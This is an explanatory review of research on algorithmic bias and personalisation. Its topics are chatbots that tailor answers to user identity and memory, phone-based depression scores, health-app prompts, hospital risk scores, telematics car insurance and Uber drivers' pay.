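These results show that the cues act through a part of the computation that engineers can find and alter, but not that the model holds a belief about who the user is. A child or a parent might mention playground games, and a model that recommends family films to both could be staying on the subject rather than inferring who the user is. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these two explanations.

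### Adaptation, worse answers and different advice

Some differences in how a chatbot treats users are desirable. Yan and colleagues point out that a child should get films suitable for children, and that suppressing the age signal could remove this protection along with the stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues think adapting to demographics may be justified in some contexts if it serves users better, but note that names don't reliably indicate a user's demographics.

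Adaptation is much harder to defend when it makes a system understand some people less well. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports tests of emotional understanding in 15 models that had user profiles added to their memory. The profiles significantly changed the scores of 11 models, mostly for the worse. Several of the stronger models also scored differently depending on whether the profile described a wealthy, well-connected user or one facing economic or social barriers. The questions had the same correct answers for everyone, so nobody gained from the adaptation.

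Advice can also differ when no answer is plainly wrong. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 American adults write requests for help with saving and investing, and gave these to GPT-5.2. The model recommended that men put more of their money into shares than women. The researchers then added a line such as "I am a man" at random to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender. This label accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended investment in diversified share funds, and differences in what men and women had written accounted for about two-thirds. Adding the writer's race had essentially no effect.

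In simulations where people followed the advice for a lifetime, requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests written by women. A third of this gap comes from the label, which is difficult to justify because the requests were otherwise identical. The other two thirds could reflect good reasons for caution, such as a woman explaining that she can't afford to lose her savings, as well as differences in phrasing that should not matter. A group-blind chatbot would still produce those two thirds.

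Users may not notice such differences if they can't see the alternative. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had two models build 800 websites from requests that varied only in the user's name and age. Personal sites built for older people were more likely to include a photo gallery, which those users might like. Online shops built for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript, the code that makes pages interactive, than those built for men. Entezami and Endres also watched 20 people build sites with their own ChatGPT accounts. These participants mostly thought of personalisation as affecting a site's content, and few shop owners would think to compare their site's code with the code a man received.

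### How closely the tests resemble real use

Researchers disagree on which cues about a user's identity to rely on. Weeber and colleagues consider real conversations the most realistic and warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much chatbots personalise, because people seldom state their age or ethnicity before asking a question. Tonneau and colleagues also want realistic cues, but point out that real conversations vary in topic, length and style, which makes it harder to say what caused a difference than when only a label changes. Both teams recommend testing several cues.

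Explicit statements about the user are less artificial than they seem in these experiments, because a chatbot's memory can supply them in ordinary use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their data from OpenAI. For 96% of the entries, the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. About 28% contained personal data as defined in European law, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are approximate, since a language model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Even so, if someone mentions an illness once, the chatbot may add it as a plain statement before later questions, and cues of this kind had the largest effects in the experiments.

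Tests without any user history miss much of the variety in the answers real users get. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked for five recommended companies, the chatbots included Tesla 93% of the time through the developers' interface but 35% of the time in real accounts. Some of this gap may come from other differences between the app and the developers' interface, and variety alone doesn't show that any group got worse answers. Artificial user profiles produced even more variety than the real accounts, so tests that use them can overstate how much answers vary.

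The cleanest test on real accounts switches memory on and off for the same person. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports such an experiment on 160 ChatGPT users in the last days before the November midterm elections. Each user's account received the same political questions twice with memory and twice without, so the researchers could separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation between answers. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The answers differed mostly in emphasis, and ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

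The results are preliminary and the effect is small, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. They concern party, which is a loose proxy for race and religion in the United States. Even with memory switched off, ChatGPT often still has access to cues such as a user's full name and approximate location. The experiment therefore measures only what memory adds, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger.

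## Studies of health and behaviour-change apps

Some health apps act on data that a phone collects in the background, such as where its owner goes and when the screen is on. Developers hope these apps will detect depression between appointments and offer help early. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* (Elbarbary and Shoib, 2026) concludes that no such tool has moved much beyond a research prototype towards validated use in routine care. Most of the evidence on how these apps treat different groups therefore comes from scores that researchers built themselves.

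### From phone data to a risk score

The phone supplies raw records, such as a GPS position every five minutes and the time of every screen unlock. Software condenses two weeks of these into a few dozen numbers. Some describe movement, such as how many places a person visited, how much time she spent at home and how closely her movements followed a 24-hour rhythm. Another common one is entropy, which measures how evenly people divide their time between places:

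H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent at place i. Someone who spends half her time at home and half at work has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who spends 90% at home and 10% at work has 0.33. Other numbers measure how much she used the phone at different times of day. The gaps between unlocks give a rough idea of when she fell asleep and how long she slept.

As with the language app, a machine-learning program learns from past users which of these numbers are associated with the target, here a high score on a depression questionnaire. It can then give a new user a risk score between 0 and 1 without her answering any questions. A clinic might phone everyone who scores above 0.7.

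Some of these calculations assume ordinary working hours. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) defined "home" as the place where a person most often was between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. For a nurse who works five nights a week, that place is the hospital, so the software would count her daytime sleep at home as time spent elsewhere. Elbarbary and Shoib list shift work, religious observance and shared phones among the things that can change such records without any change in a person's mental state.

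### Deciding when to send a prompt

A just-in-time adaptive intervention is meant to offer support when someone needs it and can act on it. Its designers choose the times at which the software determines whether to send something (decision points), the data it uses and the rule it applies. For example, an app might check four times a day and suggest a short walk if the user's risk score is above 0.7, she is free and she has not already had a prompt that day.

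Each of these choices can affect groups differently. If the score is consistently too low for one group, its members get less help than they need. If the decision points fall during their work shifts, they can't act on that help, as with the evening prompt in the earlier example.

Real systems are often simpler than this. *Digital Physical Activity Interventions for Mental Health Promotion* (Morouço and Ramadas, 2026) reviewed exercise programmes for people with mental health problems or addictions and found that few had fully specified rules for adapting in real time.

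### A depression score for 650 Americans

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, tested how such a score ranks people from different groups. They used data from 650 adults across the United States, whose Android phones recorded location and screen use for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. Every three weeks, they answered the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire on which 10 points or more indicates clinically significant depression. Six rounds gave 3,900 samples, and 46% of them reached 10 points, a high share because the recruiters sought people with symptoms.

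The researchers trained a program on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%, rotating until they had tested it on everyone. They repeated the procedure 100 times with different splits. The program was group-blind, meaning it received no information about age, sex, race, income or employment.

Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A random sample from someone with significant depression got a higher risk score than one from someone without it only 55% of the time.

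A single AUC doesn't show how the program ranks groups against each other. Suppose it scores four people:

| Person | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Employed, healthy | 0.2 |
| Employed, depressed | 0.4 |
| Unemployed, healthy | 0.5 |
| Unemployed, depressed | 0.7 |

The ranking is perfect within each group, so each group has an AUC of 1. But the healthy unemployed person ranks above the depressed employed person, which lowers the overall AUC to 0.75. A clinic with time for two phone calls would ring both unemployed people and miss the employed person who is depressed.

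Adler and colleagues used two measures that detect this kind of error. Both pick out one group and treat everyone else as "the background":

- The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) is the chance that a depressed member of the group scores higher than a healthy person from the background. A low value means that the program tends to overlook the group's depressed members.
- The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) is the chance that a healthy member of the group scores lower than a depressed person from the background. A low value means that the program tends to raise false alarms about the group.

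In the example, employed people have a BNSP AUC of 0 and a BPSN AUC of 1, and unemployed people have the reverse. The real program made milder errors in the same direction.

| Characteristic | Group with depressed members ranked too low (BNSP AUC) | Group with healthy members ranked too high (BPSN AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Employed (0.43) | Unemployed (0.38) |
| Family income | $100,000 or more (0.45) | Under $20,000 (0.42) |
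| Health insurance | Insured (0.47) | Uninsured (0.47) |
| Race | White (0.49) | Black (0.48) |
| Age | 18 to 25 (0.50) | 65 to 74 (0.46) |
| Sex | Male (0.52) | Female (0.52) |

A value below 0.50 is worse than guessing. A healthy unemployed person scored lower than a depressed person from the rest of the sample only 38% of the time. The two figures for sex are identical because both come from comparing depressed men with healthy women.

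The program tended to give higher scores to people who were older, female, Black, poor or out of work, whether or not they were depressed. It had no data on age, sex, race, income or employment, so the differences must have come from how people moved and used their phones. A good program might also produce some of these differences. If unemployed people are depressed more often, a program that can partly infer who is unemployed will raise all of their scores, much as the car insurer in the earlier example charged more for cars that men tend to drive. Adler and colleagues found that a group's actual rate of depression was consistent with its ranking in some cases but not in others.

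The differences in scores were small. After adjustment for the other characteristics, healthy unemployed people scored about 0.03 higher than healthy employed people. But a program that barely distinguishes between people gives most of them similar scores, so a shift of 0.03 can move someone past many others in the queue. The researchers worry that false alarms about healthy poor people would use up care that others need, and that men, who already seek treatment less often, would be overlooked.

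### The same behaviour with opposite meanings

Adler and colleagues suspected that the program did badly because the same behaviour is linked to depression in one group and good health in another, so they estimated the association between each behaviour and depression separately for each group. A negative estimate means more of the behaviour was associated with less depression.

| Behaviour | Less depression | More depression |
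|---|---|---|
| Regular daily movement | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (0.44) |
| Regular daily movement | Income of $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.21) | Income under $20,000 (0.30) |
| More time on the move | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (0.32) |
| More phone use in the morning | Aged 18 to 25 (−0.77) | Aged 65 to 74 (0.60) |

The numbers are logistic regression coefficients, which give the change in the log odds of depression when the behaviour rises by one standard deviation. That rise is associated with odds about 15% lower for employed people (−0.16) and about 55% higher for people on disability (0.44).

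A shared model struggles with this. Imagine a simple one that uses only the regularity of movement and learns from the study's 401 employed people and 72 people on disability. The weight it learns will be roughly the average of the two coefficients, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

(401 × −0.16 + 72 × 0.44) / 473 ≈ −0.07

The model would treat regular movement as a mildly good sign in everyone. It would rank employed people in roughly the right order but underuse the signal. It would rank people on disability backwards, because the depressed people among them tend to move more regularly and would get lower scores. Adler and colleagues used a more flexible program that could in principle have learned that regularity means different things in different circumstances, but its results suggest that it mostly didn't.

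Another problem is that young people used their phones more in the morning than older people did. The program treated morning phone use as a sign of low risk, so young people got lower risk scores and older people got higher ones. This would create a gap between the groups' scores even if morning phone use had the same link with depression at every age.

Adler and colleagues suggest that regular movement might go with depression in some groups because people who are poor or on disability may have more stressful reasons to go out, such as dealing with the offices that pay their benefits. Another possible explanation is the pandemic, since a poorly paid worker who still travelled every day in 2020 was often an essential worker who risked infection. Both explanations are plausible, but the phones recorded only where people went and not their reasons for going.

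The results also call for caution because some of the groups were small, with 43 uninsured people and 22 aged 65 to 74. The researchers compared dozens of behaviours across more than 20 groups, so a few reversals would turn up by chance. The results for income, disability and insurance are all in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but many of the same people will be in all three groups. The sample was mostly white, female and employed. The researchers also excluded 288 of the 938 participants for missing at least one round of questionnaires, and people with irregular lives may well be over-represented among them.

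The team also tried a personalised model that learned from each participant's earlier data, which raised the AUC to 0.68. However, simply assuming that people would keep giving the same answer about how they felt as in their first questionnaire gave an AUC above 0.80, higher than the model achieved with months of tracking data.

### From one campus to the whole country

Müller and colleagues found that predictions of depression based on movement can be much less accurate in a broader population. They used MindDoc, a mood-tracking app, to compare 57 students at one American university with 5,262 users across the country. Using 170 measures of movement, their model predicted at least mild depression with an AUC of 0.82 among the students and 0.57 in the wider group. In the wider group, age, sex and other demographic details gave a slightly higher AUC of 0.59, and combining all the data raised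 it only to 0.60.

The student figure is imprecise, because each test used about 11 students and an AUC from 57 people could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. A real gap is still likely. Students at one university share a timetable and a campus, so a student who stays in her room is behaving differently from most people around her. In the general population, as Müller and colleagues point out, someone may be at home all day because of small children, remote work, flu or severe depression, and these look the same in GPS data.

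The researchers built separate models for groups defined by sex, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation and whether people lived in a town, and for groups defined by pairs of these characteristics. The average AUC was 0.52, lower than that of the shared model, and the best group reached only 0.65. Larger groups did no better than small ones, even though they provided more data. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either.

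This result counts against Adler and colleagues' recommendation to build models for specific populations. If opposite patterns in different groups were the main reason for poor accuracy, separate models should have been much more accurate. Müller and colleagues may have chosen the wrong groups, because they didn't test income, employment or disability, where the link between movement and depression was later found to reverse most clearly. But a simpler explanation is that movement reveals little about depression in most people, and the reversals weaken the signal further.

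The studies also seem to disagree about bias. Müller and colleagues found no minority group for which the shared model was consistently worse, although its accuracy was often low for rural users. But they measured accuracy only within each group. This method would miss the problem in the four-person example, so their result doesn't rule out the errors between groups that Adler and colleagues found.

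The comparison is more helpful for judging the effect of the pandemic. The data from the 5,262 app users end in February 2020, before the American lockdowns, so the pandemic can't be the main reason these scores do so badly in varied populations, though it may have caused some of the reversals in the later study.

### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care had strong signals but a poor target, unlike the depression scores, which had a reasonable target but weak signals. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the system's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get such data for a commercial product.

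The system helped select patients for "care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It used insurance records, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The score predicted how much the patient's care would cost in the following year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

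It forecast costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including distrust of doctors, doctors' own behaviour, poor transport and the demands of jobs and childcare. A patient who can't get time off work to see a specialist costs less, so the system scores her as if she were healthier. Schedule constraints can therefore distort the outcome the system is trained to predict, as well as the data it uses to predict it.

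To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, and swapped patients only across racial lines. People often quote it as what a better target would achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do so in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, where they argue, soundly, that auditors should ask who chose a system's target. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on different targets, and these give a better idea of what a hospital could expect.

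| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled Black patients' share, without adding race to the model or removing any proxy variable. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

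If a company can't get a better target, leaving out some inputs may help. Using a synthetic version of the same data, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compared two models that both had cost as the target. One used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and it enrolled more Black patients.

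This is surprising because more information usually improves a prediction, but past spending mainly improves the prediction of future spending. Suppose two women have equally bad diabetes and one of them rarely sees a doctor. A model given this information will correctly predict a lower bill for her and so give her a lower priority, whereas a model given only their illnesses will treat them alike. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, in simple models, an input does harm if, once the other inputs are taken into account, it raises the prediction of the target but is associated with less of the outcome people care about, or the reverse. A company usually can't check this directly, because it uses a substitute target when it has no data on the real one.

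### Who benefits from timed prompts

Behaviour-change apps also often target a substitute for health, such as taps, because it is easier to measure. Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, show how far the two can diverge. They ran a micro-randomised trial, in which software repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a prompt. The researchers can then compare what each person does after a prompt with what they do at similar times without one.

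The trial followed 287 people with high blood pressure for up to six months. Four times a day, they had a 25% chance of getting a message that encouraged them either to move or to eat less salt. The messages took account of things like the weather and the day of the week, but their timing didn't depend on a risk score. Over 187,517 decision points, messages about moving changed step counts in the next hour by about 1%, indistinguishable from zero. Messages about salt didn't increase the number of lower-salt foods people recorded, but they almost doubled use of the app in the following hour.

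A system that learned from app use would have concluded that the salt prompts worked very well. It might also have favoured groups that use apps more. Eiselt, Kirkendall and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health*, attribute about 15% of the variation in health app use to demographics, with women using the apps more. They also name difficulty in fitting an app into daily life as a key barrier.

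Few trials of timed prompts report whether response or benefit differs by shift work, income or race. Golbus and colleagues found that the effect on steps didn't differ significantly by age, gender or recruitment site. The comparison by site offers a faint hint about race and income, since 77% of participants were white at one site, a university health system, and 42% were white at the other, a group of community health centres in Flint, Michigan. But only 45 people came from Flint, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers didn't compare participants by race, income or working hours. They counted people as available for a prompt to move only if their smartwatch had recorded a heartbeat in the previous half hour, which would exclude anyone who has to take the watch off at work.

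Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested timing more directly in *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*. Most of their participants had low incomes. For 60 days, participants received a daily text with advice on coping with the pandemic, at a random time between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and rated their mood from 1 to 9 three hours later. Among 303 people in 2020, mood was 0.18 points higher after messages sent between 3 and 6 p.m. than after morning ones. Among 266 people in 2021, the difference was close to zero.

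Even the 2020 result may have little to do with the messages, because people who got a late message rated their mood between 6 and 9 p.m., and they may feel better once the working day is over. The main results compare types of message and times of day, and don't show whether the best time differed between richer and poorer participants or between racial groups. Nobody got advice after 6 p.m., so the trials can't show what would suit someone who sleeps until the afternoon.

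Most of the evidence on shift workers does not come from trials of timed prompts. *Sleep-inducing algorithms*, an article on sleep and non-standard hours, reports that coaching and advice on sleep habits help people with standard hours but are largely ineffective for shift, on-call and gig workers. One likely reason is that the usual advice discourages daytime naps and caffeine, which can help people who have to stay alert at night. The article suggests that just-in-time interventions could adapt to changing schedules, but there is little direct evidence for this yet. *SleepSync*, an early test of a personalised sleep app for defence staff on shifts, had 13 participants.

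Fitting prompts to people's hours isn't technically difficult. In *Feasibility of ecological momentary assessment in measuring physical activity and sedentary behaviour*, shift workers received phone survey prompts from 10 a.m. to 10 p.m. on day shifts and from 10 p.m. to 10 a.m. on night shifts, and researchers adjusted these times if a worker reported a change of schedule. Golbus and colleagues let participants choose their own prompt times and change them on request. This should work well for people with fixed hours, but someone whose shifts rotate every week would have to keep asking for changes.

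## Field data on insurance and gig work that reward certain hours

When a health app ignores someone's shifts, she misses a prompt. Car insurers and ride-hailing companies tie prices and pay to when, where and how people drive, so constraints such as shift work can change what she pays or earns.

### Who works outside the daytime

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 16.4% of American employees worked non-daytime schedules in 2017–18, including evening, night, rotating and irregular shifts.

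| Group | Share on a non-daytime schedule |
|---|---|
| Black | 24.1% |
| Hispanic or Latino (any race) | 18.0% |
| White | 15.2% |
| Asian | 14.3% |
| Men | 17.6% |
| Women | 15.2% |
| Lowest-paid quarter of full-time employees | 21.2% |
| Best-paid quarter of full-time employees | 8.3% |
| Parents with a child under 18 at home | 12.5% |
| Everyone else | 18.4% |

Age probably explains part of the figure for parents, since 32% of workers aged 15 to 24 are on these schedules and few of them have children. Women work fewer such shifts than men overall, but slightly more night shifts (3.9% against 3.3%).

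Working hours are a weak proxy for race. Black people made up about 12% of these employees and about 18% of those on non-daytime schedules, but roughly three-quarters of workers on those schedules were white. If a company gave a benefit only to people with regular daytime jobs, 76% of Black workers and 85% of white workers would get it. The selection-rate ratio would be 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold used in the US as a warning sign of discrimination.

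An insurer records when people drive, which differs somewhat from when they work. A nurse working from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. is in the hospital overnight, while a barman who finishes at 1 a.m. drives home then. Older figures from the Population Reference Bureau, based on the 2006 census survey, are closer to what an insurer records. Black workers were more likely than others to arrive at work between midnight and 5 a.m., and Latino workers were the most over-represented among people who started between midnight and 6 a.m.

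### How an insurer scores driving

Telematics insurance sets prices partly by how someone drives, using a phone app or a device in the car. Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2024), in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, describe an app that gives each trip four scores from 0 to 100:

- The "attentive driving" score falls when the driver unlocks the phone more often per kilometre.
- The "conscious driving" score falls with the time spent above the speed limit and the size of the excess.
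- The "smooth driving" score falls with harsh braking, sharp cornering and other risky manoeuvres.
- The "contextual" score falls with time spent driving at night, in the rush hour or on urban roads.

The trip's total score is a weighted average, and the insurer chooses the weights. The company in this study used the scores only for feedback, but many others offer discounts or vouchers based on them. Many programmes also count mileage.

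Suppose two drivers both score 90 on the first three measures. One drives to work on country roads at ten in the morning and also scores 90 for context. The other is a nurse who drives home through the city at 2 a.m. and scores 30. With equal weights, their totals are 90 and 75. Even if the nurse drove perfectly, her total would be only 82.5. Customers rarely see the weight given to context, but cutting it to 10% would raise her original total from 75 to 84.

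### What Consumer Reports found

In 2021, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, investigated the telematics programmes of the ten largest American car insurers in *What You're Giving Up When You Let Your Car Insurer Track You*. All except USAA, which insures members of the military, veterans and some of their relatives, used time of day when scoring drivers. Their rules varied a lot. In most states, Progressive reduced the discount only for routine weekend driving between midnight and 4 a.m. Farmers confirmed that it considered the riskiest times and days but wouldn't say which they were.

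Consumer Reports concluded that such programmes may penalise people who drive to or from a late shift, who are disproportionately Black, Latino or low-income. Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, said that time of day can be a proxy for race.

The investigation's reporters read product pages, terms of service and privacy policies, checked the details with the companies (Geico didn't reply), and combined the rules with what is known about who works late. This is a sound way to identify a risk, but it can't show how large the effect is, because the reporters didn't measure premiums by race, income or occupation, and the companies generally wouldn't disclose how much each factor counted.

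In an earlier investigation that did measure prices, Consumer Reports requested 869 online quotes from nine insurers for an imaginary 30-year-old woman with a clean record (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Reports finds quoting bias at three auto insurers*, 2021). It found that Geico, Progressive and Liberty Mutual quoted higher average prices when she had less education, and that Geico and Progressive also charged more for service jobs than for managers. This method is hard to apply to telematics, because an imaginary applicant has no driving data to score. In its December 2025 *CR Testimony Regarding AI and Big Data*, Consumer Reports still said only that telematics "may result in unintended bias".

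A rough calculation suggests that the average difference by race would be modest. Suppose each worker on a non-daytime schedule, whatever their race, loses a $200 discount that all other workers receive. At the national rates above, the average loss would be $48 for Black workers and $30 for white workers, a difference of $18.

Insurers have to recover the money they give up in discounts, so drivers who don't get one can end up paying more, though insurers might object that a lost discount isn't a penalty. Six of the ten insurers told customers that risky driving wouldn't raise their premiums, at least for now. But if an insurer needs an average of $1,000 per customer from 100 customers and gives 70 of them $100 off, it has to raise the starting price to $1,070, which the other 30 pay in full. Peiris, Jeong and Zou (2025), in *Development of Telematics Safety Scores in Accordance with Regulatory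 Compliance*, examined a proposed New York rule that would let telematics lower a premium but not raise it. They found that insurers might respond by raising base premiums, although high-risk drivers could escape the increase if the people who signed up were mostly good drivers.

### The insurers' case

Insurers have two serious arguments. The first is that driving at night is more dangerous. Mark Friedlander of the Insurance Information Institute, which the industry funds, told Consumer Reports that government data show more crashes overnight because of drowsy drivers, and Travelers said its own claims fit this pattern. Neither gave figures in the article. The second is that the burden doesn't fall only on blue-collar workers, since Friedlander said emergency doctors and nurses on overnight shifts also pay some of the highest rates. This weakens the claim about class, but nurses can't change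 their shifts any more easily than cleaners can.

A higher crash rate at night isn't enough to determine what a particular night driver should pay, because some of the extra danger comes from drink, speed and tiredness. The app measures speed directly but can't detect drunkenness or tiredness, so the charge for night driving may partly reflect both, which is omitted-variable bias again. A sober, well-rested barman would then pay partly for other people's drinking, though an exhausted nurse at the end of a double shift might be paying for a risk of her own.

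The public seems unconvinced that it is fair for insurers to consider what time of day people drive. In a 2019 survey by a Stanford sociologist, which Consumer Reports cites, fewer than a third of Americans thought this was at least somewhat fair, compared with half for hard braking and sharp turns and about three-quarters for past collisions.

Insurers also argue that driving data could replace older, cruder factors. American insurers often charge more to people who rent their homes, are single, have less education, do blue-collar work or have low credit scores. Black and Latino drivers are over-represented in all of these categories, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Auto Insurance Rating Factors By Demographics* (2025). A price based on braking and phone use instead might well narrow the gap, even with a night penalty.

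Critics of telematics such as Heller and DeLong (2021) accept that it could in theory end the use of such factors. But in *Watch Where You're Going*, they wrote that in practice insurers appeared simply to add a driving score to the existing factors. They also wanted insurers to justify each part of the score separately, because a strong predictor such as mileage can make the whole score look accurate even if another part contributes nothing. California allowed insurers to collect no driving data except mileage. The issue was still disputed there in August 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America urged the state's legislators to oppose a telematics bill.

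### Replacing the old factors

Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, tested whether driving data can replace five sensitive factors. They used 100,000 artificial policies modelled on the records of a large Canadian insurer. They fitted a model that used driving data but none of the five factors, then checked whether its errors varied with each factor. If young drivers had more claims than the model predicted, for example, age contained information that the driving data lacked. They then repeated the test on the insurer's real records, and Bender (2025), in *A Telematics Case Study*, summarised which results were confirmed.

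| Factor | Result with artificial policies | Confirmed with real records? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lost most of its predictive value | Yes |
| Marital status | Lost most of its predictive value | Yes |
| Sex | Weak to begin with, then weaker | Yes |
| Territory | Lost most of its predictive value | No |
| Credit score | Somewhat weaker, but still useful | No |

Territory and credit score, the factors that were hardest to replace, are among those that worry American regulators most because of their links with race. Boucher and Pigeon had no data on race. Their driving data included rush hours and days of the week but not night driving, so the study can't show whether a night factor would help or harm anyone. Only about 10–15% of the insurer's customers had chosen telematics, and these were typically technology enthusiasts or young and risky drivers looking for a discount.

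As in the earlier insurance example, dropping a factor does not necessarily close a price gap. If mileage and braking together provide the same information as age did, young drivers as a group may still pay about as much as before.

Some industry figures suggest the old gaps between groups would partly remain. Carrier Management (2021) reports an analysis that estimated relative insurance costs from hard braking alone. People with graduate degrees came out at about 0.9 and people without a college degree at about 1.1. The gap by population density was wider, from about 0.8 in the least dense areas to 1.2 in the densest. An expert quoted in the article thinks braking is the missing explanation for why some groups pay more. But city drivers meet more traffic lights and pedestrians, so part of the difference is probably due to the streets rather than the drivers. Many insurers also set a low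 threshold for "hard" braking, a loss of 6 to 8 mph in one second. When Consumer Reports tried this threshold on a test track, ordinary stops at a junction counted as hard braking.

The most detailed figures on race come from Washington, D.C., where the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) collected insurers' records for 2019 to 2021. Insurers don't record race, so the department estimated it from names and addresses. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* reports average annual premiums of $1,031 for Black drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers and $705 for white drivers on policies covering one driver and one car. Adjusting for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors only reduced the gap between Black and white drivers from $326 to $271. Credit scores and discounts for homeowners may explain some of the remaining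 gap, but DISB had no data on either.

These prices are based mostly on traditional factors, and they are much larger than the $18 in the night-shift calculation. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) responded that insurers' pricing algorithms are "broken", but data on losses complicate that conclusion. Among policies for which DISB could compare losses with premiums, insurers paid out 60 cents for every dollar of premium from Black drivers and 36 cents for every dollar from white drivers. Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times as high as white drivers', while their premiums were only 1.44 times as high. A pricing model that tracked losses more closely could therefore widen the premium gap.

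Losses depend on more than how well people drive, though. DISB notes that wealthier people can pay for minor damage without making a claim, are more likely to park off the street and probably drive on better roads. A score based on driving would not include where the car is parked overnight, which might help Black drivers, but potholes and traffic would still affect it. DISB says that telematics could either give insurers a sound basis for setting prices or make its concerns worse, and calls for a review. No study published through 2026 appears to compare premiums by race for the same drivers under the old factors and under a driving score. An insurer could do this with its existing records and DISB's method for estimating race.

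### Uber's pay formula

The gender gap among Uber drivers is easier to explain, because researchers know exactly how the company calculated pay. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million American drivers and found that women earned about 7% less an hour than men. *The Uber Pay Gap* (2018), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes their explanation of why the usual explanations for a pay gap don't apply. Pay was based on the time and distance of each trip, not on gender. Drivers didn't negotiate pay, working longer hours didn't raise the rate, and men and women had similar passenger ratings and cancellation rates.

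Cook and colleagues attribute the entire gap to three factors, which are experience, speed and where people drove.

Drivers earn more as they gain experience on the platform. A parent who can drive only ten hours a week takes four times as long as someone who drives forty to gain the same experience, so limits on her time could lower her hourly pay even though the pay formula doesn't give full-time drivers a higher rate.

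A faster driver earns more because he covers more paid miles in an hour. Suppose a driver always has a passenger and earns 20 cents a minute and $1 a mile. At an average of 20 mph he makes $12 for time and $20 for distance, or $32 an hour. At 21 mph he makes $33, so driving 5% faster raises his pay by about 3%. An insurer's app might cut his discount if he broke the speed limit to do it.

The third factor is where people drive. Cook, Diamond and colleagues called it "preferences over where/when to work" in an early draft from 2018, but "preferences and constraints over where to work" in the published version. They explain that these preferences and constraints depend largely on where drivers live and, to a lesser extent, on safety. They dropped "when" from the description and found no sign that a taste for specific hours affected men and women differently, so the study is better evidence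 about place, speed and experience than about hours.

The change from "preferences" to "preferences and constraints" affects how to interpret the gap. Marginal Revolution's summary, "It's not discrimination", is reasonable if discrimination means paying a woman less for the same trip. But if a woman avoids a profitable area because she fears being attacked there, that is a preference only in a weak sense. Against a claim of indirect discrimination, Uber could argue that passengers benefit from prompt journeys and experienced drivers, but it would find it harder to defend any part of the gap that comes from danger to its drivers.

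Two of the five authors worked for Uber and a third was affiliated with it. This gave them data that outsiders couldn't get, but it is also a reason to want independent replication.

### Risk, choice and constraint

Records of trips and claims can link an hour, a place or a habit to higher costs or earnings, but they rarely show why someone was on the road at the time. In May 2004, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2005) asked Americans on non-daytime schedules for their main reason for working those hours. More than half (54.6%) said it was the nature of the job, and another 8.1% said they couldn't get any other job. Only 11.5% gave personal preference, though the share was 21% among night workers.

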